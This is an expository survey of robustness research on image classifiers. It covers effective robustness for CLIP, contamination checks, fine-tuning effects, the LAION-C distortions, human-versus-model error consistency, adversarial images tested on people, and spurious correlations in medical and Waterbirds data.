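Effective robustness compares a model's accuracy on new data with its accuracy on data from its own training source, which for a zero-shot CLIP model is not ImageNet. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found that models trained on YFCC looked more robust on ImageNetV2 than models trained on ImageNet when the baseline was an ImageNet test set, but less robust when the baseline was a test set drawn from YFCC. A model appears robust whenever the baseline test is unfamiliar to it, because its low baseline score leads to a low prediction for the shifted set.

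Their remedy was to use both baselines. With x and y for a model's accuracies on the two, the predicted accuracy on a shifted set is

$$\mathrm{logit}\,\beta(x,y)=w_x\,\mathrm{logit}(x)+w_y\,\mathrm{logit}(y)+b$$

Effective robustness is then the distance above a plane instead of a line. Shi and colleagues fitted the plane to models trained on ImageNet, on web pictures and on mixtures of the two. Using the plane reduced average effective robustness from 5.96 points to zero for models trained on 15 million pictures from LAION, a public web collection, and from 2.59 to 0.77 for YFCC models. In the comparison with LAION, the line accounted for 22% of the variation in accuracy on ImageNet-R, while the plane accounted for 98%.

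Part of this improvement was guaranteed, because a second predictor can't make a least-squares fit worse, and one that separates web-trained models from the rest will account for a systematic difference between them. The harder test used LAION models that other researchers had trained and that had played no part in the fit. Shi and colleagues cut the average prediction error for these models from 22.59 points to 2.63, though the models still lay 7.49 points above the plane on ImageNet-R.

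A web-trained model seems to lose about as much accuracy outside its own data as an ImageNet model loses outside ImageNet. The web-trained model is still the better choice for classifying drawings. The plane implies only that this advantage was already visible in its accuracy on web pictures.

The method also assumes that the two baseline sets resemble each other more than they resemble the shifted sets. This is doubtful if the web pictures include drawings, because a test set sampled from them would then partly measure skill at drawings. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the usual shifted sets may be more familiar to models trained on large web collections. They also could not apply the method to the original CLIP, whose training data OpenAI has not released.

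### Copies, styles and subjects

A training set can make a test familiar simply by containing the test pictures. Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's training data for near-copies of the pictures in 35 test sets, using a separate network they had trained to recognise a picture after cropping, resizing, compression and colour changes. They compared CLIP's accuracy on each whole test set with its accuracy on the pictures without a near-copy. The median overlap was 2.2%, and the overlap rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. The largest estimated gain was 0.6 points, on a set of bird photographs with 12.1% overlap.

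OpenAI's researchers could not check how many copies of test pictures their detector missed among the 400 million training pictures, and test pictures with copies may be easier or harder than the rest for other reasons. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) adds that outsiders have to take the analysis on trust because they cannot inspect the data. ObjectNet is a useful check because its pictures became public only after OpenAI had assembled the training set, so CLIP cannot have seen them. CLIP still outperformed both of the stronger ImageNet networks on ObjectNet.

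Removing copies of test images from the training data would still leave a model familiar with images of the same kind. A model that has never seen a particular sketch of a dog may have seen thousands of others. Radford and colleagues thought that CLIP's large gain on ImageNet-R probably reflected the amount of creative work in its training data. The near-copy analysis can't test that explanation, because it leaves all the other drawings in the training data.

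The subjects of the training images also have a clear effect. Radford and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 version of CLIP on YFCC and on an equally large sample of their own collection. Average zero-shot accuracy over the whole evaluation was nearly equal, at 29.6% for YFCC and 30.0% for their sample. But the YFCC model scored higher on flowers (48.6% against 21.7%) and bird species (19.9% against 4.5%), and lower on car models (3.8% against 10.9%). They guessed that Flickr photographers like birds and flowers, and that cars are more common in the rest of the web data.

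On MNIST, a seemingly easy set of handwritten digits, CLIP scored 88.4%, while logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) trained on the raw pixels scored 92.5%. A search of CLIP's training data found almost no pictures resembling these digits. Radford and colleagues concluded that CLIP does little to solve the underlying problem of poor generalisation and instead relies on a training set so broad that new data will rarely differ much from it.

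I would make a slightly weaker claim from the digits alone, because CLIP's 88.4% is far above the 10% expected from guessing, and the linear classifier had labelled digits to learn from while CLIP had none. Some ability did carry over, perhaps from printed numbers. But a model with so much training should not struggle with a task this easy, and the result shows how much its accuracy depends on having seen similar pictures. Testing such models properly requires pictures that are rare on the web, which LAION-C, a newer set of synthetic distortions, is meant to provide.

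### What fine-tuning takes away

Training a new final layer on ImageNet raised CLIP's accuracy there by 9.2 points, about as much as the field had gained in three years. Average accuracy under shift fell slightly. Accuracy rose by 5.8 points on ImageNetV2, the set most like ImageNet, but fell by 4.7 on ImageNet-R, 2.8 on sketches and 1.9 on ImageNet-A. On ObjectNet it fell by 3.8 points when both versions used ImageNet's class names. (The table shows a larger difference because the zero-shot model there used ObjectNet's own names.)

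Even a few labels had some effect. With 16 labelled pictures per class, CLIP matched its zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet but was less robust.

Andreassen and colleagues tested networks after every pass through the fine-tuning data. The effective robustness of networks pre-trained on JFT rose early in fine-tuning on ImageNet, peaked, and then fell. By the end it had vanished on ImageNetV2, though some remained on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Networks trained on ImageNet from scratch never had much effective robustness.

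In these experiments, effective robustness fell even though accuracy on the shifted pictures kept rising, because that accuracy rose more slowly than the trend line. But when its effective robustness peaked, one network correctly labelled 237 ImageNet test pictures that every standard model got wrong. That was about a tenth of the pictures that all the standard models missed, which made up 4.8% of the test set. The researchers looked through all 237 and found no pattern.

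Forgetting what it learned before does not seem to explain why the network loses effective robustness during fine-tuning. When Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet pictures back into the training kept that accuracy at 63%, but preserved no additional effective robustness on CIFAR-10.1. Changing the classes and the order of easy and hard examples did not prevent the loss either.

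Averaging weights has worked better. The WiSE-FT method keeps a copy of the network from before fine-tuning and blends the two sets of weights:

$$\theta_{\alpha}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

With α at 0 this is the original network, and with α at 1 it is the fine-tuned one. The result is a single network, so it takes no more computation to use. Shi and colleagues tried it on CLIP models trained on LAION. Measured against ImageNet alone, average effective robustness was −1.29 points after ordinary fine-tuning and 8.29 with averaging. Measured against both baselines, it was 2.01 after ordinary fine-tuning and 4.68 with averaging. Most of that 4.68 came from drawings, with 10.21 points on sketches and 7.40 on renditions, but only 0.81 on ImageNetV2 and 0.31 on ObjectNet. Shi and colleagues drew no firm conclusion, because it is unclear what counts as the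 training data of a network whose weights are an average of two others.

### Classifying with a generative model

A different way to improve accuracy under shift is to change what the network has to learn. An ordinary classifier estimates the probability of each label given the picture, and can stop learning once the background gives the answer away. A generative classifier learns what pictures of each class look like and chooses the class under which the picture is most probable:

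$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_y\; p(x\mid y)\,p(y)$$

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. To classify a picture, they added random noise to it, had the model predict that noise as if the picture belonged to each class in turn, and picked the class with the smallest average error. They trained every model from scratch on the benchmark's own data.

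The table compares their results with those of ordinary training and of the best of three methods designed to reduce reliance on spurious features. For benchmarks divided into groups, the score is the accuracy on the worst-performing group, such as land birds over water.

| Benchmark | Ordinary training | Best of three remedies | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
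| Hair colour in celebrity photographs, worst group | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Tumour slides from a new hospital | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| Satellite images from later years, worst region | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |

On Waterbirds and satellite images, the generative classifiers were on the same trend line as the ordinary networks but were more accurate on both old and new data. They were clearly above the line for hair colour and possibly for tumour slides, where the results were noisy. The diffusion model had 395 million weights and the smallest ordinary network about 26 million, but larger ordinary networks did no better.

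Li and colleagues used a small artificial problem to find out when the method helps. Each example has a core feature that averages 1 or −1 depending on the class, a spurious feature that agrees with the class 90% of the time, and many noise features. When the core feature had a standard deviation of 0.15, a simple generative method put almost no weight on the spurious feature after 16 examples, while logistic regression needed thousands. When the standard deviation was raised to 0.6, the generative method did worse on both ordinary and shifted data. It gives the most weight to the features that vary least within a class, which helps only if those are the core features.

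Classifying a picture still takes too much computation for practical use, because the model has to process several noisy copies of it for every possible class. But the gains on hair colour suggest that a broader training set is not the only way to rise above the line.

### New photographs and altered ones

Web-trained models have made much less progress on synthetic shifts, such as noise, blur, compression and automatic restyling, than on natural ones. Feuer and colleagues calculated the share of ImageNet accuracy that models kept under each kind of shift.

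| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Share kept, natural shifts | Share kept, artificial shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 32.4% | 29.9% |
| ResNet-50 with adversarial training and smoothing | 44.3% | 38.8% | 64.7% |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 59.8% | 70.7% | 39.9% |
| ViT-L/16, trained on labelled pictures | 85.2% | 66.2% | 70.9% |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 75.5% | 93.8% | 67.6% |

CLIP's ResNet-50 keeps nearly twice as large a share of its accuracy on natural shifts as the adversarially trained ResNet-50, which keeps a much larger share on artificial shifts. Differences in ImageNet accuracy affect these shares, but they can't explain why each model does better on a different kind of shift. AlexNet has similar ImageNet accuracy to CLIP's ResNet-50 but keeps less than half as much of it on natural shifts.

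In the 2026 benchmark by Huang and colleagues, zero-shot CLIP with a ViT-B/16 shows a similar split, averaging 57.20% accuracy on four natural shifts and 25.51% on corrupted pictures. The best of the 23 adaptation methods they tested raised accuracy on corrupted pictures only to 30.91%. R-TPT, a method meant to make CLIP harder to attack, raised the natural average to 59.63% but reduced accuracy on corrupted pictures to 4.54%.

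Nothing in CLIP's original training protects it against attacks. Radford and colleagues changed the training pictures only by taking a random square crop, so the network never had to give the same answer after a small, deliberate change to the pixels. They found one sign of fragility while looking for duplicates. Two copies of a picture with fur or stripes could have surprisingly different vectors if they had been resized by different methods.

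Salvatore and colleagues' search for noise that models classify confidently worked on CLIP too, but it set no perturbation budget, so it doesn't measure adversarial accuracy. To fool CLIP, an attacker only has to make an image's similarity to a wrong class exceed its similarity to the right one, and the two may differ by only a few hundredths.

Training on captioned web pictures can contribute to a strong defence against adversarial examples. Wang, Li and colleagues trained their record-setting ImageNet network on more than a billion such pictures, but unlike CLIP, it was also trained on adversarially altered versions of its pictures.

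## How do people compare with classifiers on distorted and adversarial images?

Adversarial examples and lost accuracy on new data count as weaknesses partly because people seem to have neither problem. The trained labellers in the ImageNetV2 study were as accurate on the new photographs as on the old ones. In 2018, people did far better than networks on distorted pictures, but by 2025 the best models had matched or beaten people on most of the distortions in a test designed to be unfamiliar. People still resist adversarial attacks much better than undefended classifiers do, though they are not immune.

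### Noise, blur and rotation

Most people cannot name a hundred breeds of dog, so to make the comparison fair, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, grouped ImageNet's classes into 16 everyday ones such as dog, car and chair. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, then saw patterned noise, and clicked on a category. The short exposure and the noise limit feedback between brain areas; the networks have no such feedback. The study covered twelve kinds of distortion and collected 82,880 answers, with five or six people in most experiments.

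People and the three networks classified images about equally well when only the colours were removed or changed. People did slightly better on low-contrast images, and much better on images with pixel noise, blur or rotation. The networks' errors were also concentrated in certain categories. Under heavy noise, for example, ResNet-152 classified almost every image as "bottle", while people spread their answers fairly evenly over the 16 categories.

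Training a network on one distortion improved its accuracy on that distortion but helped little on others. A ResNet-50 trained on pictures with uniform noise outperformed people on new pictures with the same noise. Another, trained on salt-and-pepper noise (scattered black and white pixels), did no better than guessing on uniform noise, though the two look much alike to people. People had never seen many of these exact distortions, so Geirhos and colleagues took the human results as proof that a visual system can generalise well to unfamiliar distortions.

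Three years later the gap had mostly closed. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested 52 models and 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures, again with 16 categories and 200 milliseconds of viewing. The best vision transformer, an attention-based network trained on 14 million pictures, had a higher average accuracy than people. The size of the training set made the biggest difference. Ordinary architectures trained on 14 million to 940 million pictures outperformed a small transformer trained on one million. But none of the networks came close to people on blurred pictures, which lack fine detail, according to *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023).

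The 2021 study also included five ResNet-50s with different strengths of adversarial training. The stronger the training, the worse the network did on random distortions, and rotating a picture by 90 degrees cut accuracy by 50%. Ford and colleagues had found that adversarial training helps with Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10, so the effect varies with the distortion and the data. Adversarial training also made the five networks rely more on shape, as people do. Evidently, neither relying on shape nor resisting attacks was enough to give a network human robustness.

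### Six distortions meant to be rare on the web

Large web collections contain plenty of blurred, noisy and badly compressed pictures, so the models that caught up in 2021 may simply have seen such distortions before. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, designed six distortions that a web-trained model should rarely have met:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of a grid with another picture of similar average colour.
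- Vertical lines redraws the photograph as short, bent strokes in its own colours.
- Glitched shifts parts of the picture sideways and pulls the colour channels apart.
- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid.
- Geometric shapes covers the picture with 150 to 1,000 circles, squares, stars and other figures.
- Stickers pastes 100 to 1,200 small patches of other photographs over it.

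Each distortion has five levels. The researchers applied them to 4,368 ImageNet photographs in 16 broad classes, which gave 131,040 test pictures. They then ran 58 vision models on these pictures.

Three kinds of evidence suggest that the distortions in LAION-C are unfamiliar. Searching the web collection LAION-400M for the names of the older ImageNet-C corruptions easily turned up similar pictures. Models performed much worse on LAION-C than on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C. The Fréchet inception distance, which compares the averages and spreads of two collections' feature vectors, was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C.

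None of this evidence measures how often such pictures occur online. A test can be hard because the distortions destroy information, not only because they are new, and the distance depends on how strong they are. Photographic mosaics and glitch art exist on the web, and a public program inspired the glitch effect in LAION-C. The evidence strongly supports the claim that such distortions are rarer than blur, but not that they are absent from training.

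Nineteen students provided the human results, giving 11,400 answers in all. They had 2.5 seconds to look at each picture, over twelve times as long as in the earlier studies, and earned a bonus for high accuracy.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model | ResNet-50 | ViT-H before fine-tuning | ViT-H after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% | 28.0% | 45.2% | 80.6% |
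| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% | 18.8% | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% | 20.8% | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% | 23.4% | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% | 21.2% | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% | 7.0% | 24.6% | 67.4% |

Guessing gives an accuracy of 6.25%. The "best person" and "best model" columns show the highest score in each row, so neither column follows a single person or model throughout. The largest EVA model averaged 67.5% over the six distortions, compared with 47.0% for the average person. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, general-purpose chat models from 2024, averaged 54.1% and 50.2%. The ResNet-50 averaged only 19.9%, even though its ordinary ImageNet accuracy is 81.2%.

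The best model clearly beat the best person on the bottom three rows and roughly tied on the top three. Each student seems to have classified 300 pictures for each of two distortions, so an individual's score has a margin of error of about six points. Taking the best of about six people also favours whoever was lucky. The human lead on mosaics and the model's lead on vertical lines are therefore both uncertain. At the strongest level of vertical lines, people outperformed every model.

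The overall average depends heavily on which distortions the designers chose. Stickers and geometric shapes hide about 62% to 93% of the object, so a classifier can score well by using the visible background, which isn't quite the same as recognising the object. Li and colleagues think the models use the background this way.

The training of the EVA and BEiT-v2 models also included filling in hidden patches of images. On images covered with stickers, the four such models in the results table scored 34.6% to 53.4%, while no other image classifier there scored above 24.6%. The advantage was not consistent across distortions, since the two BEiT-v2 models scored under 12% on geometric shapes, below the ResNet-50.

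The last two columns of the table show the results of fine-tuning one large model, ViT-H, on about 336,000 training pictures with the same six distortions. Its accuracy at the strongest level of vertical lines rose from 19.4% to 90.0%. The distorted pictures therefore still contain most of the information a classifier needs, and the model scored poorly before fine-tuning largely because the distortions were unfamiliar. The result also limits how long the test will stay useful, because developers can solve much of it by adding these distortions to the training data, without making the model better at anything else.

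### Do people and models make the same mistakes?

Two classifiers with equal accuracy can fail on entirely different pictures. Raw agreement is a poor way to find out, because two classifiers that are each right 95% of the time must agree on at least 90% of pictures even if they share no errors. Error consistency corrects for this. Let c_obs be the share of pictures that a person and a model both get right or both get wrong, and let p_h and p_m be their accuracies. Then

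$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}},\qquad c_{\text{exp}}=p_m p_h+(1-p_m)(1-p_h)$$

where c_exp is the agreement expected if the errors were unrelated. A κ of 1 means identical successes and failures, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

Suppose a person labels 80 of 100 pictures correctly and a model labels 90 correctly. If their errors were independent, we would expect both to be right on 72 and both wrong on 2, so c_exp is 0.74. If they are actually both right on 76 and both wrong on 6, the observed agreement is 0.82, and κ is only (0.82 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.31.

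On LAION-C, κ between models and people ranged from 0 to 0.4, though the caption to the paper's plot gives 0.15 to 0.45. Geirhos and colleagues found similar values in 2021 for older models and other distortions. Li and colleagues conclude that models have become more accurate without becoming more like people, and that models and people use different strategies.

The values support this less firmly than they seem to, because unequal accuracies limit how high κ can be. In the example above, even if the model failed only on pictures that the person also got wrong, κ would be 0.62. If the model were right on 99 pictures, κ could not exceed 0.08. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) notes that, in general, κ must approach 0 as a model's accuracy approaches 100%. For the overall scores of the average person and the best EVA model, 47.0% and 67.5%, the maximum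 κ is about 0.60. A value of 0.4 is fairly high relative to that maximum, though a value near 0 still means that the errors have little in common. One proposed remedy, described in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025), is to rescale κ between the limits that the two accuracies allow.

It would also help to know how far people agree with one another. LAION-C cannot provide this figure, because only one person saw each distorted picture. Other experiments suggest that it need not be close to 1:

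- *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) reports a κ of 0.22 between monkeys, about the same as between different networks.
- In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which tests how viewers group separate elements into wholes, κ between two people averaged 0.489 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.81.

The 2021 study is better evidence on this point because several people saw the same pictures. It found a clear gap between human and machine errors, and models with quite different designs tended to fail on the same pictures. More training data narrowed the gap on some of the image sets.

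Individual errors can reveal more about strategy than κ does. GPT-4o labelled a mosaic of a piece of fruit "butterfly" and explained that many of the small pictures in it showed butterflies. It apparently missed the large picture, which a person sees by stepping back. When it failed on stickers, their contents had usually misled it.

Newer models vary widely in how closely their errors match people's. *More Accurate, Less Human* correlated each model's right and wrong answers with the share of people who got each item right. The correlation was 0.53 for SigLIP, an image-and-text model that was more accurate than people, and 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.6, a general-purpose model from 2026. The task included no distorted or adversarial images, so the results do not show how these models would fail on LAION-C.

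### Attacks on people in a hurry

Researchers cannot compute the gradient of a person's answer with respect to the pixels, so they alter images to fool networks and test whether the same images also mislead people.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, built each attack to fool ten networks at once, because such attacks are more likely to work on a classifier the attacker has never seen. They gave each network an extra first layer that blurs the picture away from its centre, as the eye does. The attacks could change each colour value by up to 32 levels, eight times the usual 4, and people could see the perturbation.

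Thirty-eight people then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog or spider and snake. Each picture appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a series of flickering patterns. As a control, the researchers turned the perturbation upside down before adding it, so that it was just as strong but no longer matched the picture. On two networks that had not been used to design the attacks, the attacks worked 57% to 89% of the time, while the upside-down versions changed fewer than 1.5% of predictions.

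Most people made more errors on the attacked pictures than on the controls. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report that the error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher in what appears to be the same experiment, with the same budget and numbers of participants.

Some of that increase may come from perturbations that hide important details. When Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat-and-dog task with other people and no time limit, the error rate was still higher on attacked pictures (13.5%) than on controls (8.9%). Hidden details are harder to use as an explanation for another of Elsayed and colleagues' conditions, in which they perturbed a picture of, say, an airplane towards "dog" and made people choose between cat and dog. In all three pairs of classes, people picked the attacker's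 class more often than chance, whereas a perturbation that only hid details would not have favoured one wrong answer over the other.

### Smaller attacks and unlimited time

The 2023 study also used budgets of 2 to 16 levels and let people look for as long as they liked. Participants saw two versions of one photograph, perturbed towards different classes, and had to say which looked more like a cat, for example, even if both clearly showed an omelette. Nearly 400 people took part in each of three experiments. On average, they chose the version perturbed towards the class they were asked about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than the 50% expected by chance.

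In one experiment with an attack budget of 2 levels, people chose the answer the attack favoured on 52% of trials, while a network not used to make the pictures did so on 85.3%. The human effect is reliable across hundreds of people but amounts to about one answer in fifty more than chance. People could still recognise what was in the attacked pictures, and made few errors when asked to name it, even at 16 levels.

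This design avoids a problem in an earlier dispute. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) found that people could often predict which label a machine had given to an adversarial image. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) argued in response that people were making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour and from the short list of possible answers. When those factors were controlled, people's agreement with the machine fell close to chance. Many of the disputed images had obvious alterations or were entirely artificial, whereas the 2023 perturbations could pass for noise.

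### Attacks built with a defended network

People change their answers far more often when the attack comes from a network with adversarial training than from one without it. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used several ResNet-50s to perturb photographs of animals. People saw each perturbed image for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine classes.

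The main tests allowed changes to an image with an ℓ2 norm of up to 30, where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. Spread evenly, the largest change shifts each colour value by about 20 levels on the 0–255 scale. Its norm is roughly a quarter of the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs. Random changes of this size do not affect what people report.

Perturbations generated with an ordinary ResNet-50 barely affected people's answers. When the perturbations came from an adversarially trained ResNet-50, about 90% of answers no longer named the original animal. When the researchers designed perturbations to make people see a particular class, people chose that class 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Blending in part of a real photograph of the target class, with the same limit on how much the image could change, had no such effect. The results changed little for viewing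 times between 100 and 800 milliseconds.

This fits the account of non-robust features, which people don't seem to use. An attack on a network trained to avoid such features has to change something larger, which people can often see.

But these pictures may not fit the definition of an adversarial example, which requires that a person still sees the original class. Elsayed and colleagues could point out that people generally still saw the original class when they had no time limit. Gaziv and colleagues tested no viewing time longer than 800 milliseconds, and their perturbations often contain recognisable features of the target. Some of the pictures may have become partial pictures of another animal. If so, the experiment shows that a picture's subject can change within a fairly small pixel distance, which is a problem with the distance measure more than with human vision.

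### How large the difference is

| Attack | Budget | What people did | What networks did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues, brief viewing | 32 levels | 4 to 9 points more errors than on controls | fooled 57% to 89% of the time |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, no time limit | 2 levels | 52% of choices followed the attack (chance 50%) | 85.3% of choices followed the attack |
| Gaziv and colleagues, ordinary network as guide | ℓ2 length up to 30 | almost no effect | ordinary networks highly sensitive |
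| Gaziv and colleagues, defended network as guide | ℓ2 length 30 | about 90% of answers changed | defended networks equally affected at about half the strength |

An undefended ResNet-50 falls to 0.00% accuracy when an attack can change each colour value by about four levels. No experiment has come near reducing people's accuracy that far with changes this small. Even the defended network's attacks needed an ℓ2 length of 30, while changing every colour value by four levels gives a length of only 6.1.

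The comparison favours people in one respect, because an attacker can search directly for images that fool a network but has to guess what will fool a person. The networks in the table that were not used to design an attack had the same advantage as people, yet they still failed far more often. So unequal access does not explain the whole difference.

It is unclear how small a change could make a person misread a photograph. Random noise with an ℓ2 length of 30 has a standard deviation of about 0.08 per colour value. If such noise made a person misread even 1% of copies of a photograph, and if human decision boundaries were flat, Ford and colleagues' formula would put the nearest error only 0.18 away. The attacks that worked well on people changed images by more than a hundred times that distance. Either human boundaries are far from flat, or people have much closer adversarial examples that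 nobody can find without access to the brain.

Progress on distorted pictures does not show whether machines are also catching up with people on adversarial ones. Li and colleagues did not test their 58 models with adversarial attacks, and their descriptions of the leading models mention no adversarial training. A model can therefore beat people on pictures covered in stickers and still be fooled by a change that no person would notice.

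## When do classifiers fail badly with no adversary present?

Some networks that find tumours in tissue slides with 95% accuracy at the hospitals that supplied their training data do no better than chance at another hospital, even though nobody attacked them. Others that start with the same accuracy stay at about 95%. Results like this are the best evidence against generalising from ImageNetV2, where every classifier lost a moderate and predictable amount of accuracy.

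### Tumour slides from another hospital

The slides come from Camelyon17, one of the data sets on which Miller and colleagues found no precise linear trend. Each example is a 96-by-96-pixel patch of lymph-node tissue from a breast-cancer patient. The network predicts whether the central 32-by-32 square contains any tissue that pathologists marked as tumour. Half of the patches have tumour there, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

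Hospitals dye tissue to make its structures visible, but they stain and scan it differently, so the same kind of tissue can look pinker at one hospital and more purple at another. The 302,436 training patches come from only 30 slides at three hospitals, and the 33,560 in-distribution (ID) test patches come from the same slides. The 85,054 out-of-distribution (OOD) test patches come from ten slides at a hospital that contributed no training data.

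This explains why ID accuracy doesn't show which networks are good. A network that recognises tumour cells only in the colours of the three training hospitals' images gets the same ID score as one that recognises them in any colour, because the ID test images have those same colours.

Miller and colleagues tried several changes to training to see what caused the scatter. The table shows how well a line fits the results on the probit scale.

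| Training | R², single runs | R², averages of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| From scratch, stopped early using ID validation patches | – | 0.77 |
| From scratch, stopped early using patches from a further source | – | 0.46 |
| Pretrained on ImageNet | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| With random colour changes that imitate differences between hospitals | 0.77 | 0.95 |

Averaging over ten runs made no difference to the networks trained from scratch, so random variation between training runs is not the main cause. Pretraining on ImageNet made the problem worse. The random colour changes helped most, raising both R² and average accuracy at the new hospital, as expected if staining causes much of the problem. Single runs still differed widely, and all the networks trained this way had high ID accuracy, so it is unknown whether the tight trend would extend to less accurate ones.

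Some of the scatter may also come from the test set, because its 85,054 patches come from only ten slides and so provide much less evidence than the same number of independent patches would. Miller and colleagues imitated this with airplanes and cats from CIFAR-10 by filling a test set of 10,000 images with altered copies of a few pictures from each class. R² was 0.66 when the copies came from few originals and 0.94 when they came from many. Repetition in the training set lowered R² much less, and it was still 0.89 when the training images came from two originals per class.

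Repetition can exaggerate the differences between networks, but the network that scored 50% was still useless across the ten slides taken together. A hospital that had bought it because of its 95% score would have had no warning.

Chest X-ray results look less alarming, because in Mahbub and Biswas's comparison, scores at the original hospital predicted performance well on three of the four outside collections. Whether a change of hospital does harm therefore depends on what else changes and whether the network was relying on it.

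### Cues that give the label away

Photographs of malignant skin lesions often include a ruler, presumably because doctors measure the lesions that worry them. A network can learn to use the ruler as a cue for malignancy. *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (2023) gives this as an example of a spurious correlation, an association between a feature of the picture and its label that holds in the training data but not in new data. Its other example is the snow that often appears behind wolves.

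Average accuracy can hide such a cue almost completely. Suppose the test pictures fall into groups, each making up a share π_g of the whole. Then

$$\mathrm{acc}=\sum_g \pi_g\,\mathrm{acc}_g$$

The Waterbirds pictures fall into four groups, one for each pairing of bird type and background, and Li, Kumar and Pathak's ordinary network classified only 32.2% of the worst group correctly. A network that scored 99% on birds in matching scenery and 32.2% on all the others could still have a high average if most of the pictures had matching scenery.

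| Share of birds in matching scenery | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 95%, as in training | 95.7% |
| 50% | 65.6% |
| 0% | 32.2% |

Every row uses the same network, and only the group proportions differ. The network gets a score that most people would be happy with when the test set has the same proportions as the training set.

With two classes, an accuracy of 32.2% is also worse than guessing. Noise or blur can destroy information and push a network's accuracy down towards 50%, but accuracy falls well below that only if the network relies on a feature that now predicts the wrong class. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) tested an extreme version of this by planting an artificial cue in clinical data and then reversing it. When the cue was strong enough, ordinary training produced a model that relied on it entirely and did worse than chance after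 the reversal. Training methods designed to generalise across sources beat ordinary training by a significant margin only in these extreme cases, and even then they did poorly compared with a model trained without the cue.

Camelyon17 seems to be a different case. *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) distinguishes data sets in which a feature such as the background correlates with the class from those in which each source has its own style. A hospital's dye is closer to a style. It need not correlate with whether a patch contains tumour, but a network can learn to recognise tumour only in patches stained with that dye. Both kinds of feature can cause bad failures, but the remedies differ. Random colour changes during training can teach a network to ignore a dye, whereas replacing every background is difficult.

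### When a better score predicts a worse one

If a cue helps on the original data but misleads on the new data, the networks that use it most should be the most accurate on the original data and the least accurate on the new data. In the large comparisons, however, networks that were more accurate on the original data were mostly more accurate on the new data too.

An invented example shows how both patterns can be true. Each picture has two measurements, one of the animal and one of the background. Both average 1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1, and their errors are independent. In the new data the background measurement changes sign. A classifier gives the animal a weight of 1 and the background a weight of w, so the signal-to-noise ratios that determine its accuracy are

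$$\text{ID: }\frac{1+w}{\sqrt{1+w^2}}\qquad\qquad \text{OOD: }\frac{1-w}{\sqrt{1+w^2}}$$

| Classifier | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the background (w = 0) | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| w = 0.25 | 88.7% | 76.7% |
| w = 0.5 | 91.0% | 67.3% |
| Weighs both equally (w = 1) | 92.1% | 50.0% |
| w = 0.5, but with measurements twice as noisy | 74.9% | 58.8% |

Going down the top four rows, ID accuracy rises and OOD accuracy falls. Ordinary training would choose w = 1, which is the best setting for the original data and the worst of the four for the new data. Of the two classifiers with w = 0.5, the one with cleaner measurements is more accurate on both. A researcher will therefore see OOD accuracy rise with ID accuracy across networks of very different quality, if they were all trained in much the same way and so rely on the background to much the same degree. OOD accuracy will fall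 as ID accuracy rises if the networks are equally good but differ in how they use the background.

Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, report that OOD performance sometimes falls as ID performance rises on several real data sets, not only in artificial worst cases. They argue that earlier studies missed this because of a biased selection of models, which is the explanation the example illustrates. If Teney and colleagues are right, the network with the best ID score can sometimes do worse on new data than another candidate, and a rising trend across thousands of networks doesn't guarantee that the top few follow it.

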